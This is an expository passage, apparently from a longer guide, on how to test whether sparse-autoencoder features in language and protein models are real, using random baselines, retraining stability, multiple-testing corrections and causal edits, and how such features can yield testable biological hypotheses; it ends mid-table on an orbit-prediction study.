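Another test randomises the network instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix. The resulting networks can't predict text, but in the larger models, descriptions of their dictionary entries scored about as well as descriptions of the trained networks'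 entries. The difference was clearer in the smallest models.

A random network still turns the same word into similar activation vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find entries for single words. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell nearly to chance. One entry from a randomised network was active on "tasks", and its description mentioned jobs to be accomplished. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its description was about individuals with authority over something.

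To tell such entries from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words:

H = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of the activity that falls on word v. H is 0 for an entry that responds to one word and 3 for an entry that responds equally to eight. In the trained networks, H rose in later layers. In the randomised ones, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained networks had entries that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

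*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results for probing classifiers, which predict a property from activation vectors. Classifiers trained on activations from the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. In another experiment, a classifier predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial word vectors already accounted for about 45% of the variation, and after passing through random layers they still accounted for about 38%. The last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the network had learned some geography, but less than a comparison with chance would suggest.

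This problem could be worse in a protein model because it works with only twenty common amino acids. A randomised ESMC-6B would probably yield entries for histidine, and perhaps for histidine near cysteine. Many metal-binding sites contain that combination, so an AI agent might label such an entry "binds metal". Biohub's entries for stretches rich in certain amino acids might also have counterparts in a randomised network. To find out what ESMC-6B has learned about metal, the scientist should test how well an entry separates metal-binding histidines from other histidines, then run the same test on the best entry from a randomised copy.

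### What random baselines do not show

Heap and colleagues stress that their result doesn't mean dictionaries for trained networks lack meaningful features. They add that a random network performs a simple computation that preserves information about its input, and an autoencoder might describe that computation correctly. If so, a dictionary entry for the word "tasks" would be a true but uninteresting finding about the random network.

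In other comparisons, trained networks have done better than random ones. Heap and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because many concepts in text are rare and tied to particular words, so even a random network can pass them on. Protein sequences could resemble either text or chess in this respect.

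Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against autoencoders. Across two language models, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Some of these differences are large enough to matter. When probes used the best five entries instead of one, the BatchTopK dictionary's accuracy was 0.85, against 0.80 for the best baseline, or a quarter fewer errors.

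An average score is also weak evidence about any individual entry. Two dictionaries could both average 0.9 on interpretability even if one had thousands of entries for single words and the other had entries for ideas. The baselines therefore show that an entry isn't necessarily real just because its dictionary scores well, but they don't undermine specific evidence, such as Templeton and colleagues' experiment in which raising one entry's activation made Claude treat a multiplication as an addition.

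### Training the dictionary again

An entry that reflects something in the network would ideally reappear in a new dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activation vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7 in both cases.

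Only 42% of the 32,768 dictionary entries for a small Pythia model were shared between training runs, as were only 30% of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Dictionaries trained with the older L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

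An entry that doesn't reappear in another run may still be meaningful. Shared entries tended to have better descriptions, but one unshared entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection. Each run seems to miss some interpretable features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude, as Leask and colleagues did, that a dictionary is not a complete list of what the network uses.

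The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples of text with one trained on 500 million tokens from the same stream. The table gives the share of entries for Gemma 2 2B that met Paulo and Belrose's criteria.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
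| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was often close to the full dictionary's long before the entries agreed, so good reconstruction doesn't show that training has settled on a stable list. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of text but not its source, so text from another source might change the entries further. Two of their three example pairs had the same position in both lists, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Changing the seed as well could lower the overlap.

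The best reply to these results is that groups of entries may be stable even if individual entries are not. Ghosh and colleagues summarise a June 2026 study in which Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small subspaces that recur across runs. For example, two dictionaries might divide the circle of weekdays at different points, so that every entry differs but the entries together cover the same circle. A scientist who can't find an entry again should therefore check whether a group of entries in the new dictionary covers the same directions.

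Within a single dictionary, an entry should also respond consistently to passages with the same meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 by rewording passages without changing their meaning and checking whether the same entries stayed active. Raising the number of active entries from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but rare entries then stayed active only 50% of the time on average, down from 65%. Rare entries often score just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording lets another entry take their place.

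Huang and colleagues counted an entry as rare if it was active between 0.5% and 5% of the time. The average entry in Biohub's main dictionary is active at 0.4% of amino acids, so most of the entries a biologist would care about could be at least as unreliable as those rare ones. For proteins, the closest thing to a paraphrase is the same protein from a related species. If the metal-binding entry is active at the histidine in a human enzyme, it should usually be active at the corresponding histidine in the mouse version.

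### Correcting for 1.6 million tests

Suppose the scientist now compares all 16,384 entries with 100 annotations from protein databases, such as "binds zinc" or "crosses a membrane". That makes 1,638,400 tests. The p-value of a test is the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the entry and the annotation were unrelated. Even if every pair were unrelated, about 5% of the tests, or 82,000, would have a p-value below 0.05, and each entry would seem to match five annotations on average.

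The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a famous example of this mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some regions appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05 / 1,638,400, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of any false match to at most 5%. This threshold is strict enough to discard many real but weaker associations.

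The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false matches among those the scientist accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

pᵣ ≤ r × 0.05 / 1,638,400

The scientist then accepts the first r associations. If r is 10,000, the cutoff is about 0.0003. Chance alone would produce about 500 p-values that small, or 5% of the number accepted. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, so it is only approximate for a dictionary with overlapping entries.

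With enough data, a very weak association can have a tiny p-value. With ten million independent amino acids, a correlation of 0.002 would pass even the Bonferroni threshold, but an entry that weakly related to metal binding would be useless for finding metal sites. Amino acids from related proteins aren't independent, which makes ordinary p-values too small. The scientist should report the size of each association and treat each protein family as one observation.

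A held-out check deals with selection more directly. The scientist uses half of the protein families to choose the best entry for each annotation, then tests only those 100 pairs on the other half. The Bonferroni threshold for 100 tests is 0.0005, which is much easier to meet.

The new data also give a less biased estimate of each association's strength, because the highest score among 16,384 candidates is usually partly due to chance. For example, one of Goodfire's labels scored much lower on the second half of its proteins. Splitting the proteins at random would not be enough, since near-copies of the same protein could be in both halves.

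Neither check replaces a random baseline. Histidine is common at metal-binding sites, so an entry for histidine in an untrained network would pass both checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly reports that, in its own examples, the correction removes weak correlations but leaves effects that are large compared with guessing, even if a random network typically produces effects as large.

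### Changing the feature

An entry can pass all of these tests without affecting the network's predictions, since later layers may not use it. The scientist therefore has to change the entry and see what happens to the output.

Researchers should use an entry's description to predict the result before the experiment. If an entry represents metal binding, switching it off at known metal sites should lower the probability that ESMC-6B assigns to the histidines and cysteines there. It should have little effect on histidines with other functions. Raising the entry at a suitable site elsewhere should make metal-binding amino acids more likely. The same change to randomly chosen entries should have weaker effects, as it did when Lu and colleagues tested the direction for electric charge in three folding networks.

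A successful edit is weaker evidence if a search chose which entries to change. In the Paris test, a training procedure selected the entries to copy from tens of thousands, and copying them worked about as well with the soft-frozen decoder. A prediction made in advance about a single entry is much less likely to succeed by chance.

A failed edit can mislead too, because a network may have several routes to the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a small system. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off A changes nothing, because B still does the job, and the reverse is also true. Someone could therefore explain the system by A alone, by B alone, or by both. Setting a part to 1 when the input is 0 separates these explanations:

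| Test | Actual output | Predicted from A alone | Predicted from B alone | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

ESMC-6B might likewise predict the histidine from both an entry for metal binding and one for zinc fingers. If switching off the metal entry has no effect, the scientist should switch off both together and raise each one separately. The changes to try are obvious in this small system, but in a large network the backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments will reveal them.

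### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat every explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data. Researchers would first specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

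where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the smallest L.

If several explanations tie for the smallest error, the evidence can't single one out, and researchers should report them all. In the system with two copies of X, the explanations that use A alone, B alone, or both all have zero error when the questions cover only ordinary inputs. Preferring the simplest doesn't break the tie, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. If the questions also cover what happens when researchers set A or B to 1, only the explanation that uses both has zero error.

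The proposal also calls for a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with random networks. If researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks, they can calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is enough for a single claim. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold for all 1.6 million pairs of entries and annotations would take more than 30 million random networks, so this test suits a few entries the scientist has already selected. Controls that need less compute include randomising one block of the network or shuffling the annotations.

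The paper argues that better methods won't make the proposal unnecessary, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and tests on new data, are themselves statistical remedies. People who believe that each network runs one true algorithm, and that researchers should simply find it, also need evidence that rules out the alternatives, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether they are right.

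A harder problem is that researchers choose the questions and could pick ones that favour the explanation they like. The proposal requires them to disclose their choice, but disclosure doesn't ensure that the questions are good. For example, a test of metal binding that compared metal sites only with random positions would favour an entry that merely detects histidine. Adding histidines that don't bind metal would reveal that the entry doesn't distinguish them from those that do.

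The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. A scientist can therefore browse Biohub's worst-described entries freely, as long as they then run these tests on any promising pattern with proteins that weren't used to find it.

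## Turning a feature into a hypothesis about nature

Once an entry has passed these tests, the scientist knows something about ESMC-6B, for example that it represents metal binding and uses it to predict the histidine. A hypothesis about nature must be a claim about proteins that an experiment could contradict, such as "This uncharacterised protein needs a metal ion to work". A biochemist could test this by removing the metal and seeing whether the protein stops working.

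An entry can lead to such a hypothesis in two ways. If it tracks a property biologists already know, it may reveal that property in a protein where nobody has noticed it. If it tracks a property nobody has named, the property itself may be the discovery. Researchers have so far had much more success with known properties.

### Finding known properties in new places

*InterPLM*, the 2024 study that used Claude to describe protein features, also matched features with database records. The researchers trained a dictionary of 10,240 entries for each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. They then compared the entries with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites and zinc fingers, using the score

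F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the entry's active amino acids that belong to the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's regions in which the entry is active at least once. An entry counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

One entry was active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch of several hundred amino acids, and almost nowhere else. If recall counted single amino acids, it would be 0.011 and F1 would be about 0.02. Counting regions raises both to 1. That seems fair, since the entry does pick out these domains, but it means a match shows where an entry is active, not what it represents. This entry may track something specific to those two positions.

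Up to 2,548 entries in a layer matched a concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. When the researchers ran the same test on the individual numbers in ESM-2's activation vectors, at most 46 matched, covering 15 concepts. The dictionary had 32 times as many candidates, which inflates the gap; about 25% of its entries matched, compared with 14% of the numbers. Those numbers also belong to the residual stream, so the result isn't evidence against the MLP neurons that researchers returned to in 2026. A control with shuffled weights is more convincing, because dictionaries for the shuffled network matched none of the biological concepts, although hundreds of their entries matched single amino acids.

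Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature was active at a fixed position in an enzyme pattern called the Nudix box. It activated strongly on a protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, already listed a Nudix motif there. InterPro also already had a label for a protein-cutting domain that Swiss-Prot lacked.

A third entry led to a real hypothesis. Its feature was active in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, right next to the places where one of these enzymes binds a sugar compound and magnesium. *InterPLM* proposes that the enzymes without binding-site labels have binding sites at the corresponding places. Changing those amino acids would test this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

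Features of DNA models also match known biology. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) studied a small network trained on the human genome and found that some dictionary entries marked places where particular proteins attach to DNA to control genes. Precision was fairly high but recall varied, so an entry's activity is stronger evidence for a site than its inactivity is against one.

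### Using ESMC-6B to predict what an enzyme does

Hu and colleagues moved from database labels to predictions for new proteins. Biochemists sort enzymes into seven main classes by the type of reaction they speed up, and then into subclasses. The researchers collected 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes from 161 subclasses and set aside 974 for testing.

For each protein, they averaged the activity of all 16,384 entries along the sequence. In the simplest version, they recorded only which 64 entries had the highest averages. In another, they also recorded the averages. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the subclass. They compared it with BLASTp, a standard tool that searches for similar sequences and copies the label of the closest relative, and with a classifier that used only fragments of three amino acids.

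| Method | First guess correct | Correct subclass among five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter fragments | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| Dictionary, 64 strongest entries | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| Dictionary, averages added | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found no relative for 123 of the 974 test proteins, and each of these counted as an error. For the other 851, its first prediction was right 784 times, or 92%. The best dictionary version got 834 right overall, a lead of 50, which is smaller than the number of proteins for which BLASTp found no relative. For those 123 proteins, the 64-entry version had the correct subclass among its five predictions 62% of the time. It therefore makes sense for a biologist to run BLASTp first and use the dictionary when BLASTp finds nothing.

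It is less clear how much better BLASTp does when it finds a relative. Hu and colleagues also grouped the test proteins by their similarity to the training proteins, and BLASTp scored higher in every group. In the least similar group, BLASTp's five guesses included the correct subclass 93% of the time, against 66% for the 64-entry version. But they report that this group contains 61% of the test proteins, which would limit the 64-entry version to 77% overall, and they report 88.5%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The overall totals imply a much narrower gap, with about 95% for BLASTp and 92% for the 64-entry version.

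In a harder test, the classifier was trained without a whole subclass and then had to identify which of the seven main classes that subclass belonged to. Using the dictionary, it was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% using fragments. It recovered 68% of hydrolases but only 23% of isomerases, which rearrange molecules. This suggests that some of the dictionary's information about the type of chemistry carries over to unfamiliar enzymes, though this test didn't include BLASTp.

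The entries can also suggest an experiment. Suppose the classifier classifies an uncharacterised protein as a hydrolase, and an entry for a hydrolase's catalytic site is active in that protein. A biochemist could test whether the protein splits suitable molecules, then replace the amino acids at that site and test again. But no single entry accounts for such a prediction, so the biochemist should look at all the entries that contributed to it. Even the best entry for hydrolases removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty over whether an enzyme is a hydrolase (0.025 units of mutual information).

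Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 clusters of poorly understood proteins in the ESM Atlas as possible enzymes. They began with clusters that had at least one recognised domain but no protein of known function, then kept those whose domain names contained words such as "hydrolase" or "kinase". This search didn't use the dictionary, so the number doesn't measure what ESMC-6B has discovered. The breakdown by enzyme class adds up to only 24,567 clusters, about 14% of the total. No experiments have yet shown how many of the candidates are enzymes, but the classifier could be tried on them.

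### Starting from a scientific question

Matching entries with database labels can't find a property that the database lacks. An alternative is to choose something measurable, such as the temperature at which a protein unfolds, and ask which entries predict it, without having to name the entries first.

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, did this with a larger ESM-2 model. One task was to predict where in the cell a protein ends up. They averaged each entry's activity over the protein, trained a linear classifier on the averages, and examined the entries with the largest weights. Several of the top entries for the cell nucleus were active on nuclear localisation signals, short stretches that cause the cell to carry a protein into the nucleus. One detected a type of signal in which 10 to 12 other amino acids separate two positively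 charged groups, despite the variation in the gap.

Biologists already knew about these signals. Adams and colleagues argue that if they hadn't, the result would have been a strong hypothesis to test. That is plausible, since biologists could easily replace the charged amino acids and check whether the protein still reaches the nucleus. Many variants of the signal remain unknown, and the same entries could help find some of them.

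Other predictive entries would have led to weaker hypotheses. One that helped predict that a protein is located outside the cell was active only on cuticle proteins, which form the outer skeleton of insects. These proteins all end up outside the cell, so the entry is predictive, but it doesn't show how they get there. In an early layer, the best entry for predicting helices marked proline, an amino acid that tends to occur where helices end. An entry can predict an outcome without tracking its cause, much as a single-cell model can learn which genes are active together without learning which gene controls which.

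Experiments can separate these cases. Adams and colleagues also looked for entries that predict whether hamster cells, which drug makers use to produce proteins, will successfully make a given human protein. The entry that best predicted failure marked a site that binds ATP, the cell's main energy carrier. They suggest that the foreign protein interferes with the cell's metabolism. If so, altering the site so that it no longer binds ATP should help the cells make the protein. If proteins with such sites are hard to produce for some other reason, the change should make little difference.

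Features that track whole protein families make this problem common. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes a study in which Gujral and colleagues expanded protein representations from, for example, 480 numbers to 20,000 entries and had Claude compare them with known properties. The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* describes the study as one of several similar papers published around the same time. The entries most often tracked protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. Proteins in a family share many properties through common ancestry, so an entry that tracks the family will predict all of them. Gujral expects to learn new biology this way only once the models become much more powerful.

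Researchers have applied the same approach to photographs. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied two species of *Heliconius* butterfly that have evolved to look almost identical. They trained dictionaries on the activation vectors that an image network produced for 24,800 photographs, then ranked the entries by how well they separated the species:

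selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

Here P is the chance that a random photograph of one species activates the entry more than a random photograph of the other. Selectivity is 0.9 if P is 0.95, and zero if the entry's activation doesn't distinguish the species. The ranking requires only the species names, not a list of traits.

The researchers tested three pairs of subspecies, each with one subspecies from each species. In all three, the top-ranked entry corresponded to a trait that experts already use to tell the two subspecies apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. In each pair, three to five of the top five entries matched such traits, according to a team member who knows the butterflies well. One entry also exposed a labelling error, because the photograph that activated it most strongly among those labelled as one species showed the other.

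The method is useful for narrowing thousands of entries down to a few that an expert can examine. However, a similar test on photographs of fish found common body parts more reliably than rare ones. Templeton and colleagues had found the same pattern for London boroughs and chemical elements. Beattie and colleagues describe their results as a test of the instrument and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

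### Why a discovery can look like a meaningless feature

Up to two of the top five butterfly entries in a pair did not match a known trait. These entries might show a difference that no biologist has noticed, or something irrelevant, such as how one museum lights its specimens. The tests that made the other entries credible compared them with known traits, so those tests can't distinguish these possibilities.

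This selection problem affects most of the work on protein features. In *InterPLM*, fewer than 20% of the entries matched a Swiss-Prot concept. An unmatched entry could track an undiscovered property, a known property that the database doesn't cover, or nothing coherent. One entry was active on a helix-like coil of strands that biologists know well but Swiss-Prot does not label. Reference lists can also be short. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of animals, plants and fungi had only about 350 in 2025, because finding one by experiment takes much work.

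A feature that helps prediction may still not reflect anything in nature. Adams and colleagues found a dictionary entry that is active mainly on long runs of alanine and helps predict whether a protein sits in a membrane. They don't know what these runs do. The entry might reflect a bias in the training data, a fault in ESM-2 or the dictionary, or an unknown biological mechanism.

The problem is worse for molecules with few annotations. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studied Boltz-2, a network that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together and how strongly they bind. The researchers could account for 53% of the variation in Boltz-2's predicted binding strength using 291 of 16,384 dictionary entries. Most of the ten most influential entries were active on the small molecules and not on the proteins. Few annotations exist for the parts of such molecules,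 so the researchers could not say what these entries meant. The entries also predict Boltz-2's estimates, which may differ from binding strength measured in a laboratory.

Even a good test will let many meaningless entries through if real discoveries are rare. Suppose that 12,000 entries in a dictionary have no known match and that 1% of these, or 120, track an undiscovered property. A test that passes 80% of the real ones and 5% of the others would let through 96 discoveries and 594 meaningless entries. A biologist who followed up the entries that passed would find a real property only 14% of the time. A second test with the same error rates, independent of the first, would leave 77 discoveries and about 30 meaningless entries, raising the success rate to 72%.

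The second test therefore needs a different source of evidence. Researchers can compare the three-dimensional shapes of the regions where an entry is active, as Silberg and colleagues did. They could also match ESMC-6B's entries against Swiss-Prot as it stood five years ago, then count how many of the unmatched entries match experimental annotations added since. ESMC-6B was trained on sequences alone, so it could not have learned the later labels. The count would give a rough minimum for how many of today's unmatched entries correspond to something real.

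### The dispute over known and unknown concepts

Some researchers doubt that dictionaries are worth the effort. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Simpler classifiers had done better in the team's own tests on detecting harmful requests, and two large comparisons gave similar results.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises those comparisons. For each of 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one classifier on the activation vectors of the language model Gemma 2 9B and another on the dictionary entries for the same vectors. The dictionary gave no overall advantage, even when examples were few, the labels contained errors, or one answer was much more common than the other. In tests by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected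 the concepts better than the dictionary entries did. Asking a model to include a concept in its answer also worked better than raising the value of a dictionary entry.

These results make sense because a dictionary rebuilds the activation vector imperfectly, so a classifier that uses its entries is missing some of the vector's information. If someone can supply labelled examples of a concept, a classifier trained directly on the vector can use everything in it.

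A test in biology gave a similar result. Evo 2 is a network trained on DNA from all domains of life, and its developers found a dictionary entry for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the entry on other genomes. In some it marked the prophages cleanly, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636 on average, against 0.680 for a classifier trained for the task on Evo 2. The entry did well for something learned without labels, but the classifier is the better choice for a biologist who only wants to find prophages.

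The results for proteins are more mixed. Adams and colleagues found that dictionary entries predicted protein properties about as well as the original vectors in all four of their tasks, and that in most layers the entries predicted helices and strands better.

Peng and colleagues reply that all the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept first. They argue that dictionaries are for finding concepts researchers could not have named in advance. Movva and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same people, studied what makes people click on a news headline. They trained a dictionary on numerical representations of headlines, picked the entries that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model for ideas, and human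 raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Unreliable entries do less harm here because the researcher can test a hypothesis without them. Suppose an entry suggests that surprise attracts readers. The researcher can label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks. An entry that missed half of the surprising headlines would be useless as a detector, but it could still suggest this hypothesis.

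The distinction fits the evidence well, but "unknown" has a limited meaning here. Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the answer, even if the concept is familiar. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, and the discovery is that it is linked to clicks. A scientist hoping for new biology may need a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

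| What the researcher lacks | Example | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only a detector for a known concept | Finding prophages in a genome | A classifier trained on labelled examples, usually |
| The link between a familiar concept and an outcome | Which familiar traits attract clicks or separate two butterflies | A dictionary, followed by a direct test of the link |
| The concept itself | What the runs of alanine do in a membrane protein | A dictionary can supply candidates, but few results show how often they are real |

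The argument about unreliable entries also fails when researchers have no concept for what an entry responds to. Without that concept, they can't label new data independently of the entry, so they can't easily check the entry for mistakes.

Dictionaries do seem better at finding candidates than older methods that also work without labels. Beattie and colleagues tested how many kinds of object in everyday photographs had an entry that detected them reasonably well. An ordinary dictionary covered 26% of them and a nested one with TopK covered 58%, compared with 3% for clustering the activation vectors and 8% for the directions of greatest variation. This supports Peng and colleagues, although the objects were all familiar.

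### Evidence from laboratories and patients

Database labels and behaviour inside the network are both indirect evidence about nature. Some studies have gone further and compared features with measurements of real proteins or people.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses deep mutational scanning, which makes many single changes to a protein and measures how well each version works. The researchers trained a dictionary on normal proteins and selected entries that matched known functional sites. For each change, they counted the positions where one of these entries became less active than normal. Changes that affected more positions caused a greater loss of function in the laboratory, even though the dictionary was not trained on these measurements. In five sets of experiments on kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups, the affected positions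 clustered in a region where damage was already known to be harmful.

This is good evidence that the entries track something that matters in real proteins. It is not a confirmed discovery, because the measurements already existed and the harmful region was known. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, come closer to a new claim. They studied an ESM-2 model adapted to predict how much heat a nanobody, a small type of antibody, can withstand. In its features they found known stabilising factors and further amino acids that might help. A laboratory could check these by making the altered nanobodies and heating them.

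The most striking laboratory result from the Evo models came in 2025, when King and colleagues used them to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built roughly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This confirms that the models' output can be biologically sound. But a laboratory success supports a feature only if the feature led to the prediction, and this work did not depend on features, so it doesn't show that the prophage entry or any other feature is correct.

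A finding about Alzheimer's disease passes that test. In January 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente reported on a network that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. When they examined what its predictions relied on, fragment length stood out. Researchers had not previously reported it as a marker for Alzheimer's. The two companies then built a simpler classifier on fragment length, and it also worked on a separate group of patients.

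Fragment length is a familiar quantity with an unexpected link to Alzheimer's, and it can be measured without the network. The result from the second group of patients makes it less likely that the link is due to chance. Before doctors could rely on fragment length, a trial would have to follow new patients and show that it can distinguish Alzheimer's from other brain diseases. The result also doesn't show whether the disease or something else about the patients changes the fragments, or how the change happens.

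### Teaching a network's concepts to chess players

People may be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone has named it. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself rather than from human games, so any concept it learned that people don't have would be new to chess.

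They didn't use a sparse autoencoder. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so they compared the activation vectors along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along one it rejected, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, while keeping the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plans have more of.

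Many of these directions would be useless to people, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They kept a direction only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that illustrated the concept, chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also removed directions that were as easy to build from positions in human games as from positions in AlphaZero's games. The remaining directions were probably teachable and new to people.

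Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles without any verbal explanation of the concepts, and tried a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first.

This is some of the best evidence that people can learn from what a network represents, and it supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism over Boge's worry that people may lack the necessary concepts. But four players are too few to show whether they learned the particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style. And because the score measured how often they found AlphaZero's moves, it doesn't show that they would win more games.

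Biologists could try something similar with an unexplained feature in ESMC-6B. They could compare proteins in which it is active with closely related ones in which it isn't, then predict where it will be active in proteins they haven't seen. If their predictions improved with practice, they would have grasped the pattern, even without a name for it. AlphaZero's superhuman play is a reason to think its chess concepts are worth learning, but the biologists would still have to alter the pattern in a real protein and measure what changes.

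## Checking whether the network learned the mechanism

A laboratory can test the hypotheses in the previous section separately, so they could be right even if nothing in the network explained them. A scientist may also hope to read off a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how they interact to produce what we observe. Even a perfect reading of the network can reveal the mechanism only if the network learned it in training.

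Planetary motion shows how prediction can succeed without a mechanism. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where it will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant. The same law applies to falling objects and tides, about which the ellipses tell us nothing.

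### An orbit predictor without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only on positions would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded every body's position at regular intervals. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next value, much as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, the network accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

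Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on 100 new tasks, giving it only a few examples of each. The way a network fills the gaps between examples reveals its inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to settle on. The answer to each task depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine a planet's motion under Newton's laws. A network that had learned to represent orbits by these quantities should have given similar answers for two orbits whenever the quantities were similar. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for very similar ones.

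In a more direct test, the researchers trained the network to output the strength of the force on a planet. They then looked for the law behind the network's answers using symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of 1,000 answers each.

| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
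| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
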